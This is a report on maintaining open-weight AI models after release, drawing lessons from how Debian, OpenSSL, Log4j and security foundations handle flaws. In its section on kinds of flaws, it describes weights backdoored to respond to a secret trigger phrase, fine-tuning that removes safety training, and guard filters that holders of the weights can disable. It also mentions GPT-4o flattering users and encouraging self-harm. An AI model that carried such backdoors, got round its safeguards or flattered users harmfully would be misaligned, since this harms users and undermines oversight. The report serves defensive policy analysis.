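# Stewardship of Open-Weight AI Models After Release: Patching, Flaw Disclosure and Withdrawal

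## Open-weight models after release and the work of maintaining them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually without the data or code that produced them. The parameters, or weights, are numbers learned in training, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Once the weights are public, people copy them, alter them and build products on them, and the developer has no control over those copies. Makers of shared software have faced a similar problem for decades, because when someone finds a fault in a program, the repair has to reach the thousands of people who have copied it. Software has foundations, distributions and a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to help with this. Whether comparable bodies could do the same for open models depends on what there is to repair and where the copies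 go.

People often call these models "open source", which overstates what developers release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can correct the source code and rebuild the program, but an open-weight model is closer to the finished program than to its source. Without the training data and code, nobody outside the company can rebuild the model to fix a fault. They can only adjust its weights or add software around the model.

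### One release, followed downstream

Suppose a company publishes a chat model with eight billion parameters (weights) on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up about 16 gigabytes, too much for many laptops, so a volunteer compresses it. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. Using four bits shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Another volunteer converts the file to a format that a different program can read. A medical supplier fine-tunes the original by training it further on clinical notes, which adjusts the weights for that work. A hobbyist then merges the medical version with a second model by averaging their weights, and uploads the result under a new name. A small software firm builds the merged model into an app for clinics, whose staff never learn which model the app uses.

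Each of these altered models is a derivative, or fork. The company that made the original is upstream, and everyone who builds on its release is downstream. The clinic app is three steps downstream of the company, and nobody in between had to tell the company anything.

Intermediaries like the volunteers in this story account for a large share of real downloads. Longpre and colleagues describe how they compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a community account that republishes models in ready-to-run form, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek under its own name and 4.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. The ten most downloaded models of that year included a compressed copy of Meta's small Llama 3.2 and an archive copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The original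 developer can therefore publish a corrected file without reaching the many users who get their copies from someone else.

These chains also cross borders. According to a Hugging Face survey, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarized the survey that August in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

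A hosted model is much easier to change than an open-weight one. The operator keeps the weights on its own servers, so a new version reaches all users at their next request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it cannot revert the copies people have already downloaded.

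Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, with nominees from more than 30 countries. They write that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to all users, whereas developers of open-weight models "cannot guarantee that updates will be adopted by users". Downstream developers also inherit any flaws in the original model.

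Some users value having a model on their own disk because it does not change without warning. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members said they chose open models partly for reliability, privacy and local control, and partly to escape the instability of hosted platforms. Pushing repairs into every copy would take away some of that control and stability, so any body that wanted the copies repaired would have to persuade users to accept the changes.

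### How many copies, and how much use

By December 2026 Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models, including more than 170,000 derived from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn survey. In September, about one in seven new repositories came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer survey, reports 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day.

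Alibaba's own count is much higher. The company told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months. Alibaba may be including copies on other sites, but the count also depends heavily on the definition of a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts a model only if its uploader tagged the parent, the parent is on the report's list of about 1,500 leading models, and the derivative has more than five downloads. It leaves out re-uploads in formats meant for local use to avoid inflating the number of fine-tunes. This is sensible for measuring influence, but a maintainer would want those re-uploads included because each carries the parent's flaws.

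Download totals are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because they can overstate or understate it. Lambert and Brand point out that automated tests and bots inflate the totals, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers may count as a single download. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 still draw a disproportionate share of raw downloads, because outdated software keeps downloading copies that hardly anyone uses.

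Other measures do suggest heavy use. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Ongoing maintenance and updates were named as an obstacle by 24%, close behind computing costs at 27% and security, privacy or compliance at 26%. Mozilla also reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. These requests go to companies that host the weights, and a host can replace a model for all its customers at once. Flaws are therefore easier to fix for some users of open models than the number of copies would suggest.

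Downloads are also concentrated in a small share of models. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer survey, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 of the 2.96 million models, which is still a long list, but one an organization could conceivably work through.

### Five kinds of problem

People use "flaw" for faults that need different repairs, so a proposal that suits one may be useless for another. The examples below of a software bug, a tampered file and a bad template are invented to illustrate this.

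Some flaws are in the software that runs a model. A weight file does nothing until a program loads it and does the arithmetic. If the program uses a length written at the top of the file without checking it, and copies more data than it has room for, an attacker could craft a file that takes over the computer. This is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, a weakness that lets someone violate a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An ordinary patch, a change that repairs a known flaw in an existing release, can fix it. The patch leaves the weights unchanged and protects every model that the program loads.

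Someone can alter a popular model's weights so that a secret phrase triggers harmful behavior, then re-upload the model. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification give single actors more chances to do this. The repair is to replace the tampered file with a clean copy and prove that the copy is clean. An exact copy is easy to verify because the publisher posts a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which anyone can recompute and compare. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so a mismatch on a derivative doesn't prove tampering. Anyone who built on the tampered copy has to start again from a clean one.

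Sometimes a model's settings are wrong even though the weights and the program are sound. Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's, and a small template inserts those markers whenever the model runs. If a volunteer drops a marker while converting the file, the model may keep generating text past the end of its answer or treat a user's text as the operator's instructions. Correcting a few lines fixes the problem, but every re-upload with the old template needs the same correction, and users who see bad answers will probably blame the model. Lee and colleagues urge developers to make new releases work with community tools from the first day, so that volunteers spend less time on "remedial maintenance".

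A behavioral flaw is unwanted model behavior outside the intent of its design, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. GPT-4o's flattery is one example. Derivatives can also acquire flaws that their parent models lacked. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. Because there is no faulty line of code to correct, a maintainer can instead alter the weights or add a guard model, a separate model or filter that checks inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who holds the weights can switch such a filter off. A fix is also harder to verify than a fix for a software bug such as an overflow, because testing can show only that the model misbehaves less often on the prompts tested.

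A model that gives competent help with making a biological weapon is working well, and people who want to misuse that help will not install an update that removes it. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so defenses can at most make safeguards laborious to undo. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

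The word "repair" therefore hardly applies to dangerous capabilities. Work done before release is more promising. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than adding defenses afterward, although Casper and colleagues mention one filtering attempt that failed when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. After release, a hosting site can take the model down. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misuse but does little to stop a determined person, who can find another copy. There is also little time to prepare. 凤凰网 reports that leading open models reach scores similar to those of the best closed models within two to five months on some benchmarks.

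### The six tasks of a steward

Here, a steward is a body that takes lasting responsibility for maintaining something, even if it neither made nor owns it. Its work divides into six tasks.

1. Receive reports. A person who finds a flaw needs somewhere to send it, and somebody there has to reproduce the fault and judge how serious it is.
2. Identify affected versions. The steward works out which releases and derivatives have the flaw. For models this calls for lineage, the record of which model a derivative came from, and how.
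3. Make a fix, and test that it works without breaking something else.
4. Get the fix adopted. Operators have to hear about it, trust it and install it.
5. Retire old versions. The mild form is deprecation, which marks a version as no longer recommended or supported while it may remain available.
6. Pay for the work, including the years when nothing dramatic happens.

Open-weight models can need maintenance long after release because some people keep using them. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that describes users of open models as nomads who move on as soon as a better model appears, so that models go out of date quickly and there is less reason to repair them. But Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama models still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives between May 2025 and March 2026. Meta released little in that time, so people were still building on old weights. A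 model inside a product may stay in use even longer, since replacing it means testing the whole product again.

### How losses multiply

The tasks depend on one another, so moderate failures at each add up to a large one overall. The example below uses invented rates for a hypothetical flaw in a model with 1,000 derivatives.

| Step | Success rate | Derivatives left |
|---|---|---|
| The steward identifies the derivative | 60% | 600 |
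| The steward reaches its operator | 50% | 300 |
| The fix works on that derivative | 70% | 210 |
| The operator installs it | 40% | 84 |

The steward has repaired 84 of 1,000 derivatives, or 8.4% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084), even though each of the four rates is at least 40%.

Perfecting any single step would still leave most derivatives unrepaired. If the steward could identify every derivative and nothing else improved, the share repaired would rise to 14%. A fix that worked on every derivative would raise it to 12%, and full adoption would raise it to 21%, because adoption is the weakest step in the example. To repair half of the derivatives, the steward would need an equal success rate of about 84% at each of the four steps.

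The calculation weights all derivatives equally, but if use is as concentrated as downloads are, a steward that began with the most popular derivatives could repair far more than 8.4% of actual use. A bug in a widely used program for running models is even easier to fix, because the program's maintainers can patch it without tracing any derivatives. For a dangerous capability, the 8.4% figure overstates the protection a fix provides, because the operators who accept the fix are mostly people who were never going to misuse the model, and someone who intends to misuse it needs only one unrepaired copy.

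## Debian and Log4Shell: carrying fixes into other people's software

A Linux distribution is an operating system made up of thousands of programs that other people wrote. Debian, which volunteers have run since 1993, collects the source code of those programs, builds them to work together and offers them as packages from one archive. It acts as a steward of code that it neither wrote nor owns. When someone finds a flaw in a package, Debian repairs its own copy, so users don't have to go back to the original developers.

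About every two years, Debian settles on a version of each program, tests the collection and publishes it as a stable release. After that it changes as little as possible, because people who run servers want their systems to keep behaving the same way. A program's developers usually fix a flaw in their newest version, which may also bring new features and new bugs. Debian's maintainers instead backport the fix, which means they adapt the lines that repair the flaw to the older version in the stable release and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

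### One flaw, from private report to update

OpenSSL is a library of shared code that many programs load to encrypt their connections. On December 14, 2025, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE privately reported that OpenSSL could overrun a reserved space in memory while reading one kind of encrypted message. Attackers can use such an overrun to crash a program and sometimes take it over. Igor Ustinov wrote the fix, according to OpenSSL (2026), and the project rated the flaw high severity. It was one of a batch of 12 flaws, all of which AISLE found with AI.

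On January 13, OpenSSL warned the distributions through a private mailing list for their security contacts. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules. People who report a flaw should consider telling the program's developers first, and they must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away, preferably less than seven. Until that date, members may use the information only to prepare fixes for their own users. They may not hint at it to customers, and they must report any leak they cause.

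Membership is also restricted. A distribution needs users outside its own organization, a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within ten days of disclosure, and someone to vouch for it. A distribution that only rebuilds another's packages is normally not admitted, because early notice would not help it release fixes sooner. Many accounts that repackage open models seem to be in the same position, though an account that converts files could use the notice to have its converted copy ready on the day of disclosure.

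Debian's changelog for the repaired OpenSSL package is dated January 24, three days before the flaw became public in OpenSSL's advisory of January 27. The changelog lists each repair by the flaw's public identifier, its CVE ID (Debian, 2026). About four hours after the advisory, Bonaccorso (2026) announced Debian's fixed packages in a cryptographically signed message, *Debian alert DSA-6113-1 (openssl)*.

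OpenSSL advised its users to move to a newer version. Debian instead kept the versions it had and added patches (*DSA-6113-1* and, for the oldest of the three releases, *DLA-4490-1*).

| Debian release | OpenSSL version | OpenSSL's advice on this flaw | What Debian shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.5.4 | Move to 3.5.5 | 3.5.4 with patches |
| 12 | 3.0.18 | Move to 3.0.19 | 3.0.18 with patches |
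| 11 | 1.1.1w | Not affected | 1.1.1w with patches for seven other flaws in the batch |

Somebody had to work out which flaws each version had, and the first answer was incomplete. On February 10, Jan Lübbe of the company Pengutronix reported that a second type of message triggered the same flaw, and OpenSSL revised its advisory.

Debian's build servers compile the patched source code into packages for each type of processor. A user's machine checks Debian's security archive for updates, verifies the archive's signature, and downloads the new package. If the owner has turned on automatic upgrades, the machine also installs it. Programs already running keep the old library in memory until they restart. For people who update less often, Debian gathers the fixes into periodic point releases. Debian (2026) published one in May and told users that those who frequently install security updates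 would have few packages left to change.

### How long the secrecy lasts

Between January and October 2026 the list received 139 embargoed reports, and the median embargo lasted 6.73 days (Openwall, 2026). Some ended much sooner than planned. In May the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported two Linux flaws to the list, together known as Dirty Frag, which let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. He asked for a five-day embargo, but the details were public after four hours, and distributions had to hurry out their patches (Infosecurity Magazine, *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

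AI may make embargoes less useful, because people with similar tools can find the same flaw within weeks of each other. The maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote in April that he was tempted to assume anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in private. Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree. In one case from OpenSSL's January batch, Fort reported a lesser flaw in September 2025, and OpenSSL (2026) received an independent report of it 33 days later.

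One rediscovery doesn't settle whether to give up embargoes, and giving them up has a drawback. Debian was preparing its OpenSSL packages 11 days after the private warning. Without that head start, its users would have been waiting for a fix while attackers read the advisory.

### Support for old releases

Debian supports a stable release for about three years, and a long-term support (LTS) project then extends this to five. A group of volunteers and companies separate from the regular security team does the later work. Much of the money comes through Freexian, a French company that collects fees from organizations still running old releases and pays Debian contributors by the hour. Freexian also sells extended support, which can bring the total to ten years.

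Debian 12 reached the handover to long-term support (LTS) in the summer of 2026, three years after its release, when Debian (2026) published the release's fifteenth and final regular update. Debian 11 was already in LTS when OpenSSL's January flaws came out. OpenSSL had ended free support for version 1.1.1 in September 2023, so the LTS contributors were patching a version that OpenSSL no longer patched for the public. They could do this because they had the source code and the right to change it, and because sponsors with old servers were willing to pay.

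The sponsors pay to meet their own needs, and everyone else who runs the old release gets the same packages free. A steward for open models might also get money from companies that have built and tested a product around one model and would rather pay for its upkeep than repeat the tests with a new one.

### Code copied inside other programs

Debian can fix a flaw in OpenSSL for programs that load the shared library by replacing that library. If a program's developers have instead copied OpenSSL's code into their own, replacing the library leaves the flaw in that program. Debian calls the copied code an embedded copy. It is the closest thing in software to a model derivative, because it inherits the original's flaws, and the original's maintainers may not know it exists.

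Debian tries to get rid of these copies. Under its policy, explained in Debian Wiki's *Embedded code copies*, a package should load the shared library even when the program comes with its own copy. The security team keeps a list of the remaining copies alongside its record of vulnerabilities. The list also covers forks, so the team can check whether each fork has the same flaw as the original. Any Debian member can edit the list, and outsiders can send in additions.

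In 2007, *Bits from the Testing Security team* was already asking for help completing Debian's list of embedded code copies. Its example was poppler, a library for reading PDF files, whose code was also inside several PDF viewers. One respondent objected that linking to a shared version was not always practical. When pip, the standard installer for Python packages, began bundling its dependencies, Rivera had to add 86 lines to the list (*python-pip now embeds its dependencies*).

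Generating warnings from the list has proved harder than maintaining it. A flaw in the compression library zlib probably also affects the file-copying program rsync, which contains some of zlib's code. A script from 2009 flagged such cases automatically, but Debian's *Detect missing package assignments for embedded code copies* notes that it raised many false alarms. A program may contain a copy without using it, or its developers may have copied the code before the flaw appeared or fixed it themselves, so a person has to check each case.

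Debian holds the source code of everything in its main archive, and anyone can search all of it for a distinctive line from the faulty function. Copies of a model are harder to find. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so there may be no exact match to search for, and the record of which model a derivative came from may be missing. Hugging Face also hosts millions of models, compared with tens of thousands of packages in Debian. But a shared, editable list of known copies doesn't require source code, and Debian's has been useful for almost twenty years despite its gaps.

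### Log4Shell: a fix that had to climb the chain

Debian's process works best when one organization controls the archive and programs share their libraries. Java developers mostly instead download libraries from a public repository, Maven Central, and pack them into their own products. Fixes can spread slowly under these conditions, as they did after a flaw in one of those libraries, Log4j, became public in December 2021.

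Log4j keeps a program's log, a record of events such as sign-in attempts. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up values on other computers while it wrote an entry. If the entry contained a certain expression with an address in it, Log4j contacted that address and could run the code that came back. To exploit this flaw, soon called Log4Shell, an attacker only had to get a program to log that expression, for instance by typing it into a username box.

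The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, traced how the flaw was disclosed. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported it on November 24 to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j. Apache decided an embargo was impractical because so many people used the library, and its volunteers worked on the fix in public. They posted a release candidate on December 6. Three days later, a Chinese security company published a screenshot of a working attack. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had found the flaw by studying the release candidate, but could not confirm this.

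Apache released version 2.15.0 on December 10, earlier than planned. Researchers were now examining Log4j closely and found more flaws, and Apache published three more upgrades by December 28. An organization that applied each upgrade promptly had to patch four times in under three weeks. Many organizations were still searching for the library, since nobody had a "customer list" for Log4j or a record of the products that contained it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the problem.

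The Open Source Insights team at Google (2021) counted the Java packages on Maven Central that had at least one version affected by the flaw. By December 19, its corrected count was over 17,000, about 4% of all packages there. By comparison, the average security advisory affected 2% of packages and the median one less than 0.1%. The team's first count, on December 16, was 35,863 packages, or over 8%, which was too high because it included packages that used only a harmless part of Log4j.

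Most of these packages did not use Log4j directly. A shopping site might use a payment toolkit, which uses a search library, which uses Log4j, and the site's developers may never have heard of Log4j. In Google's first count, about 7,000 of the 35,863 packages depended on Log4j directly. For more than 80%, the flaw was more than one level down, most often five levels and in some cases nine. These proportions are approximate because they come from the uncorrected count. The shopping site's developers have to wait for the search library's maintainers to publish a repaired version, and then for the payment toolkit's maintainers to adopt it.

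Java's conventions slowed the fix further. A Java package usually specifies the exact version of each library it was built with, so maintainers at every level of the dependency chain have to update the version number and publish a new release. JavaScript packages often use the newest compatible version, so rebuilding a program brings in the fix, though Google points out that it can also bring in new problems. People who keep a model on their own disk so that it won't change make the same choice as Java developers.

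Within a week, 4,620 packages, about 13% of the first count, had a fixed version. The corrected count of December 19 put the share at 25%. Google called the early response a "massive effort", and it was quick for the field. The team found that fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical Java advisories had ever published a fix. All these figures count published fixes, which users still had to install.

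The best evidence of which Log4j versions people used after the fix comes from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells tools for managing dependencies. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) found that 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025, or 42 million, were still vulnerable versions. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reported that Sonatype's figure was 40% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, so the share fell by 2024 and then stayed level.

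The 42 million downloads are not a count of exposed computers, because automated systems download the same file again every time they rebuild a program, and three cloud companies account for 86% of Maven Central's traffic. The share of downloads is more informative than the total. Four years on, 87% were safe, which is a good result for a repair that nobody could force on anyone. But Log4Shell was among the most famous software flaws, and a free fix had been available since the first weeks, so a lack of warnings is unlikely to explain the remaining 13%.

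Sonatype blames the habit of pinning a version number in one project and copying the file into the next, with nobody responsible for revisiting it. In some countries 20% to 45% of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable, while in others the share has fallen below 10%. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that, across open-source software, about 95% of vulnerable downloads already had a fix.

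Sometimes a fix exists only in a version that is hard to upgrade to. A known flaw in commons-lang, a common Java library, is fixed in version 3.18.0, but developers still download version 2.6 because moving to the 3 series means rewriting parts of their own programs. A backport of the fix to 2.6 would spare them that work. Companies now sell backports for software that its authors no longer maintain.

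The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, but it warned that nobody collects reliable figures on exploitation.

### What the repair process needs

Debian could publish its OpenSSL repair on the day the flaw became public because its maintainers had the source code, could read the faulty function, and could apply a small fix from version 3.5.5 to version 3.5.4 without disturbing the rest of the code. These conditions are nearly always present in software. With an open-weight model, usually nobody can say which weights produce a given behavior, and further training to correct one behavior may alter others.

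Debian also has to show that a package really came from the source code it publishes. It does this with reproducible builds. If two people compile the same source in the same way and get identical files, nobody has added anything during the build. *Free software activities in August 2026* (Lamb, 2026) lists a month of the steady work this takes, including three new versions of diffoscope, a tool that shows exactly where two files differ, and the sorting of many packages by what stops them from building identically. An outsider can't make this check on a model without the training data and code. Even with both, a large training run is expensive to repeat, and small differences in how the hardware orders its arithmetic can lead to different weights.

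Debian also has an update channel. A Debian machine checks for updates because its owner chose a system that does so, and it can verify that they come from Debian. A weight file on a disk has no built-in way to check for updates, although companies that distribute models through their own apps can add one. Log4j had source code, reviewable patches and willing maintainers, but vulnerable copies stayed in use for years, mostly because there was no common update channel.

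Debian's methods fit chat templates and the programs that run models, since a maintainer can patch either one without changing the weights. The methods are harder to apply to the weights, and Debian has already argued about whether to accept weights at all.

### Debian's argument over AI models

The main section of Debian's archive admits only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which among other things require source code. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a general resolution, which is how the project's members vote on policy. It would have kept AI models out of the main section if they were released under a free license but without their original training data or program. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight seconders. The text left open whether such models could go into the separate "non-free" section, and it called their release under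 permissive licenses a "generous act".

Zhou's supporters applied an old rule, that source code is whatever a person needs to study and rebuild a program, and concluded that a model's weights alone are not enough. Some also hoped to change what developers release. A reply in the mailing-list thread *General Resolution* (2025) recalled Debian's part in getting the Qt library relicensed in 2000, and argued that "there are battles we can win", especially if other projects joined in. An early draft had included the opposite option, accepting these models as free software. One objector, in *need your help on the AI-DFSG general resolution prepration* (2025), thought that adopting it would put Debian on the side of AI companies against writers and publishers suing over the use of their work.

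The main practical argument against the proposal was the cost of storing raw training data. The person who mentioned Qt doubted, in the same reply, that this was the real difficulty for the models already in Debian 13. Storing the data for a large chat model would be harder. Readers of the news site LWN (2025) worried that a cautious rule would be hard to relax once in place, even if its supporters meant it to be temporary.

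The rule's requirements were also unclear. One commenter at LWN asked about a model that anyone can run with free software but whose training program needs CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for computing on its chips. Debian could have all the training data for such a model and still be unable to rebuild it with the tools in its own archive. The commenter also described a rival proposal by Thorsten Glaser, which would allow some models into a side section of the archive, with their training data in "non-free", if Debian had permission to redistribute that data.

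Zhou withdrew the resolution on May 8, before any vote. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was "underprepared" and that a vote would give an unconvincing result, but he kept the right to bring the proposal back. Debian's members voted on eight AI proposals in August 2026, but *General Resolution* (2026) concerned the use of language models within the project, not the packaging of models. Debian still has no agreed rule on models without training data.

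The argument was mostly about freedom, but it also applies directly to maintenance. Debian's security team promises support only for the main section, and it can keep that promise because it can rebuild everything there. If Debian put an open-weight chat model in the main section and someone then found a backdoor in the weights, the team could not make a clean version itself and would have to remove the package or wait for the developer to publish a new file.

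Debian already faces this limit with firmware, the small programs that many network cards and graphics chips need to run. Manufacturers often release firmware without source code. Since a vote in 2022, Debian's official installer has included such firmware from a separate section of the archive. Debian checks that it has permission to distribute the files and passes on the manufacturers' updates, but it can't repair the files if a manufacturer stops maintaining them. A distribution could carry open-weight models on the same terms. Users would get signed copies and a channel for updates, but the distribution's maintainers wouldn't be able to write the fixes themselves.

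## From Heartbleed to Akrites: foundations that pay for and coordinate repairs

Debian can distribute a repair only after somebody, often a volunteer or a very small team, has written it. Before 2014, the companies that relied on these people rarely paid them. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, changed this. OpenSSL is the encryption library that Debian patched in January 2026.

### Heartbleed and the first fund

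A computer can check that an encrypted connection is still open by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, which the other computer sends back. The message includes its own length, but OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and get back that byte followed by almost 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory, such as passwords or the server's private encryption key.

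On April 7, 2014, OpenSSL published a fix for the flaw that became known as Heartbleed. The essential repair was a length check a few lines long. But the faulty code had been in OpenSSL's releases for two years, and about half a million websites were running it. An attack left no trace in ordinary logs, so careful operators also had to replace their keys and ask users to change their passwords.

OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. Contract work brought in more, though never over $1 million a year. Clients tended to pay for features they needed, and nobody was paying to have old code reviewed again.

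That same month the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts open-source projects and raises money for them, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected programs. It also ranked Debian packages by risk, to find projects as vulnerable as OpenSSL before attackers did.

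The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation set up in 2020, took over this work. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 117 member organizations and $5.8 million invested in 14 critical projects, an average of about $414,000 each. OpenSSF's technical council also awarded $663,248 to the foundation's own initiatives, up from $100,000 in 2024. Among the results, more than 60 projects received money for security work and developers fixed 52 vulnerabilities. These repairs were made upstream, and as Log4j showed, users may take years to install them.

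A related fund, Alpha-Omega, began in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. It pays for security staff at the most important projects and for automated searches across thousands of smaller ones. One grant supports a security team at the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that employs developers of the PHP programming language. According to *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026), the team used the grant to hire Scherzer for a short period in September 2026. His job was to work through a backlog of bugs, many from AI-assisted reports, that did not count as vulnerabilities but were worth fixing.

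### What money could not settle: the xz backdoor

Lasse Collin had maintained xz, a set of compression tools, for well over a decade. In 2022 several people on the project's mailing list complained that he was slow and pressed him to share control. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches for months, and Collin gradually gave Tan the right to change the code and publish releases. The complaints probably came from Tan's accomplices or from fake identities Tan had created.

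In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's library, and the backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands through that program. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where other developers would have been more likely to read it. Debian's reproducible builds could not detect the tampering, because the script was part of the source that Debian received.

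Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while looking into why logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. It had reached Debian's testing versions but not its stable release.

A salary might have made Collin harder to wear down, and a paid colleague might have compared the archive with the repository. But a fund looking to support someone at xz in 2023 could easily have chosen Jia Tan, who was active, competent and apparently willing to do dull work. Anyone who takes over a neglected project on behalf of a foundation needs the same access Jia Tan got. But the foundation can at least verify its staff's identities and require a second person to approve each release.

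### Akrites

By 2026, AI tools were finding flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that different researchers using the same tools were reporting the same flaws, which had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many earlier AI-written reports had been worthless, but by spring 2026 a growing share were correct, so maintainers could no longer dismiss them.

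The Linux Foundation announced Akrites on June 25, 2026, to coordinate the response. Its announcement, *Linux Foundation and Industry Leaders Launch Akrites* (2026), lists 19 founding members, if Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub count as one. They include the AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, banks such as Citi and JPMorganChase, and several companies that sell security for open-source software. Alpha-Omega provided the initial funding.

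Akrites combines a shared security incident response team with a single process for coordinated disclosure. If five companies find the same flaw in a library and don't coordinate, its maintainer receives five reports, perhaps with conflicting patches. Under Akrites, the companies send their reports to the response team, which merges them, confirms the flaw and takes it to the maintainer with a proposed repair. The fix then goes into the project's code "on maintainers' terms", and everyone learns of the flaw at the same time.

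Each member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee based on which of three tiers it joins, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The 19 founders would supply between 19 and 190 engineers. That is a lot by the standards of OpenSSL in 2014, but they have to cover every critical project that Akrites takes on.

The members' reports go through a platform based on VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) built in 2020. VINCE lets whoever found a flaw discuss it with the affected developers and a coordinator. Akrites is adding language models to spot duplicate reports and draft patches. Its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told Poireault in August that thousands of reports had already arrived and that about 30% were duplicates. Members were about to test the platform itself for security holes,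 and Robinson said Akrites would release the finished code for others to use.

Robinson expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September. The public record does not make clear whether it did, or what Akrites has fixed since, so the case for Akrites still depends on its design and its founders' promises.

Akrites also has competitors. Poireault counted at least five such projects announced within two months, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, Chainguard's Athena and NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance. In July the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. A researcher who finds a new flaw now has several places to report it instead of one, so the duplicates that Akrites removes could reappear across coalitions.

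### The maintainer of last resort

Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, so that fixes to the latest version reach everyone promptly. This role is the closest equivalent in software to a steward for abandoned models.

Somebody first has to decide that a package has no maintainer. A person who hasn't answered email for a month may be ill or on holiday. The people who pressed Collin to give up control of xz also argued that it needed more attention than he could give it. Akrites then has to publish the repair. If only the absent maintainer has the password to the package's page, the hosting site has to transfer control. Otherwise Akrites can only publish a fork under a new name, and each user has to learn that it exists and switch to it.

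The promise covers only the latest version. This keeps the work manageable, but it leaves out users who can't easily upgrade, like the Java developers still downloading version 2.6 of commons-lang.

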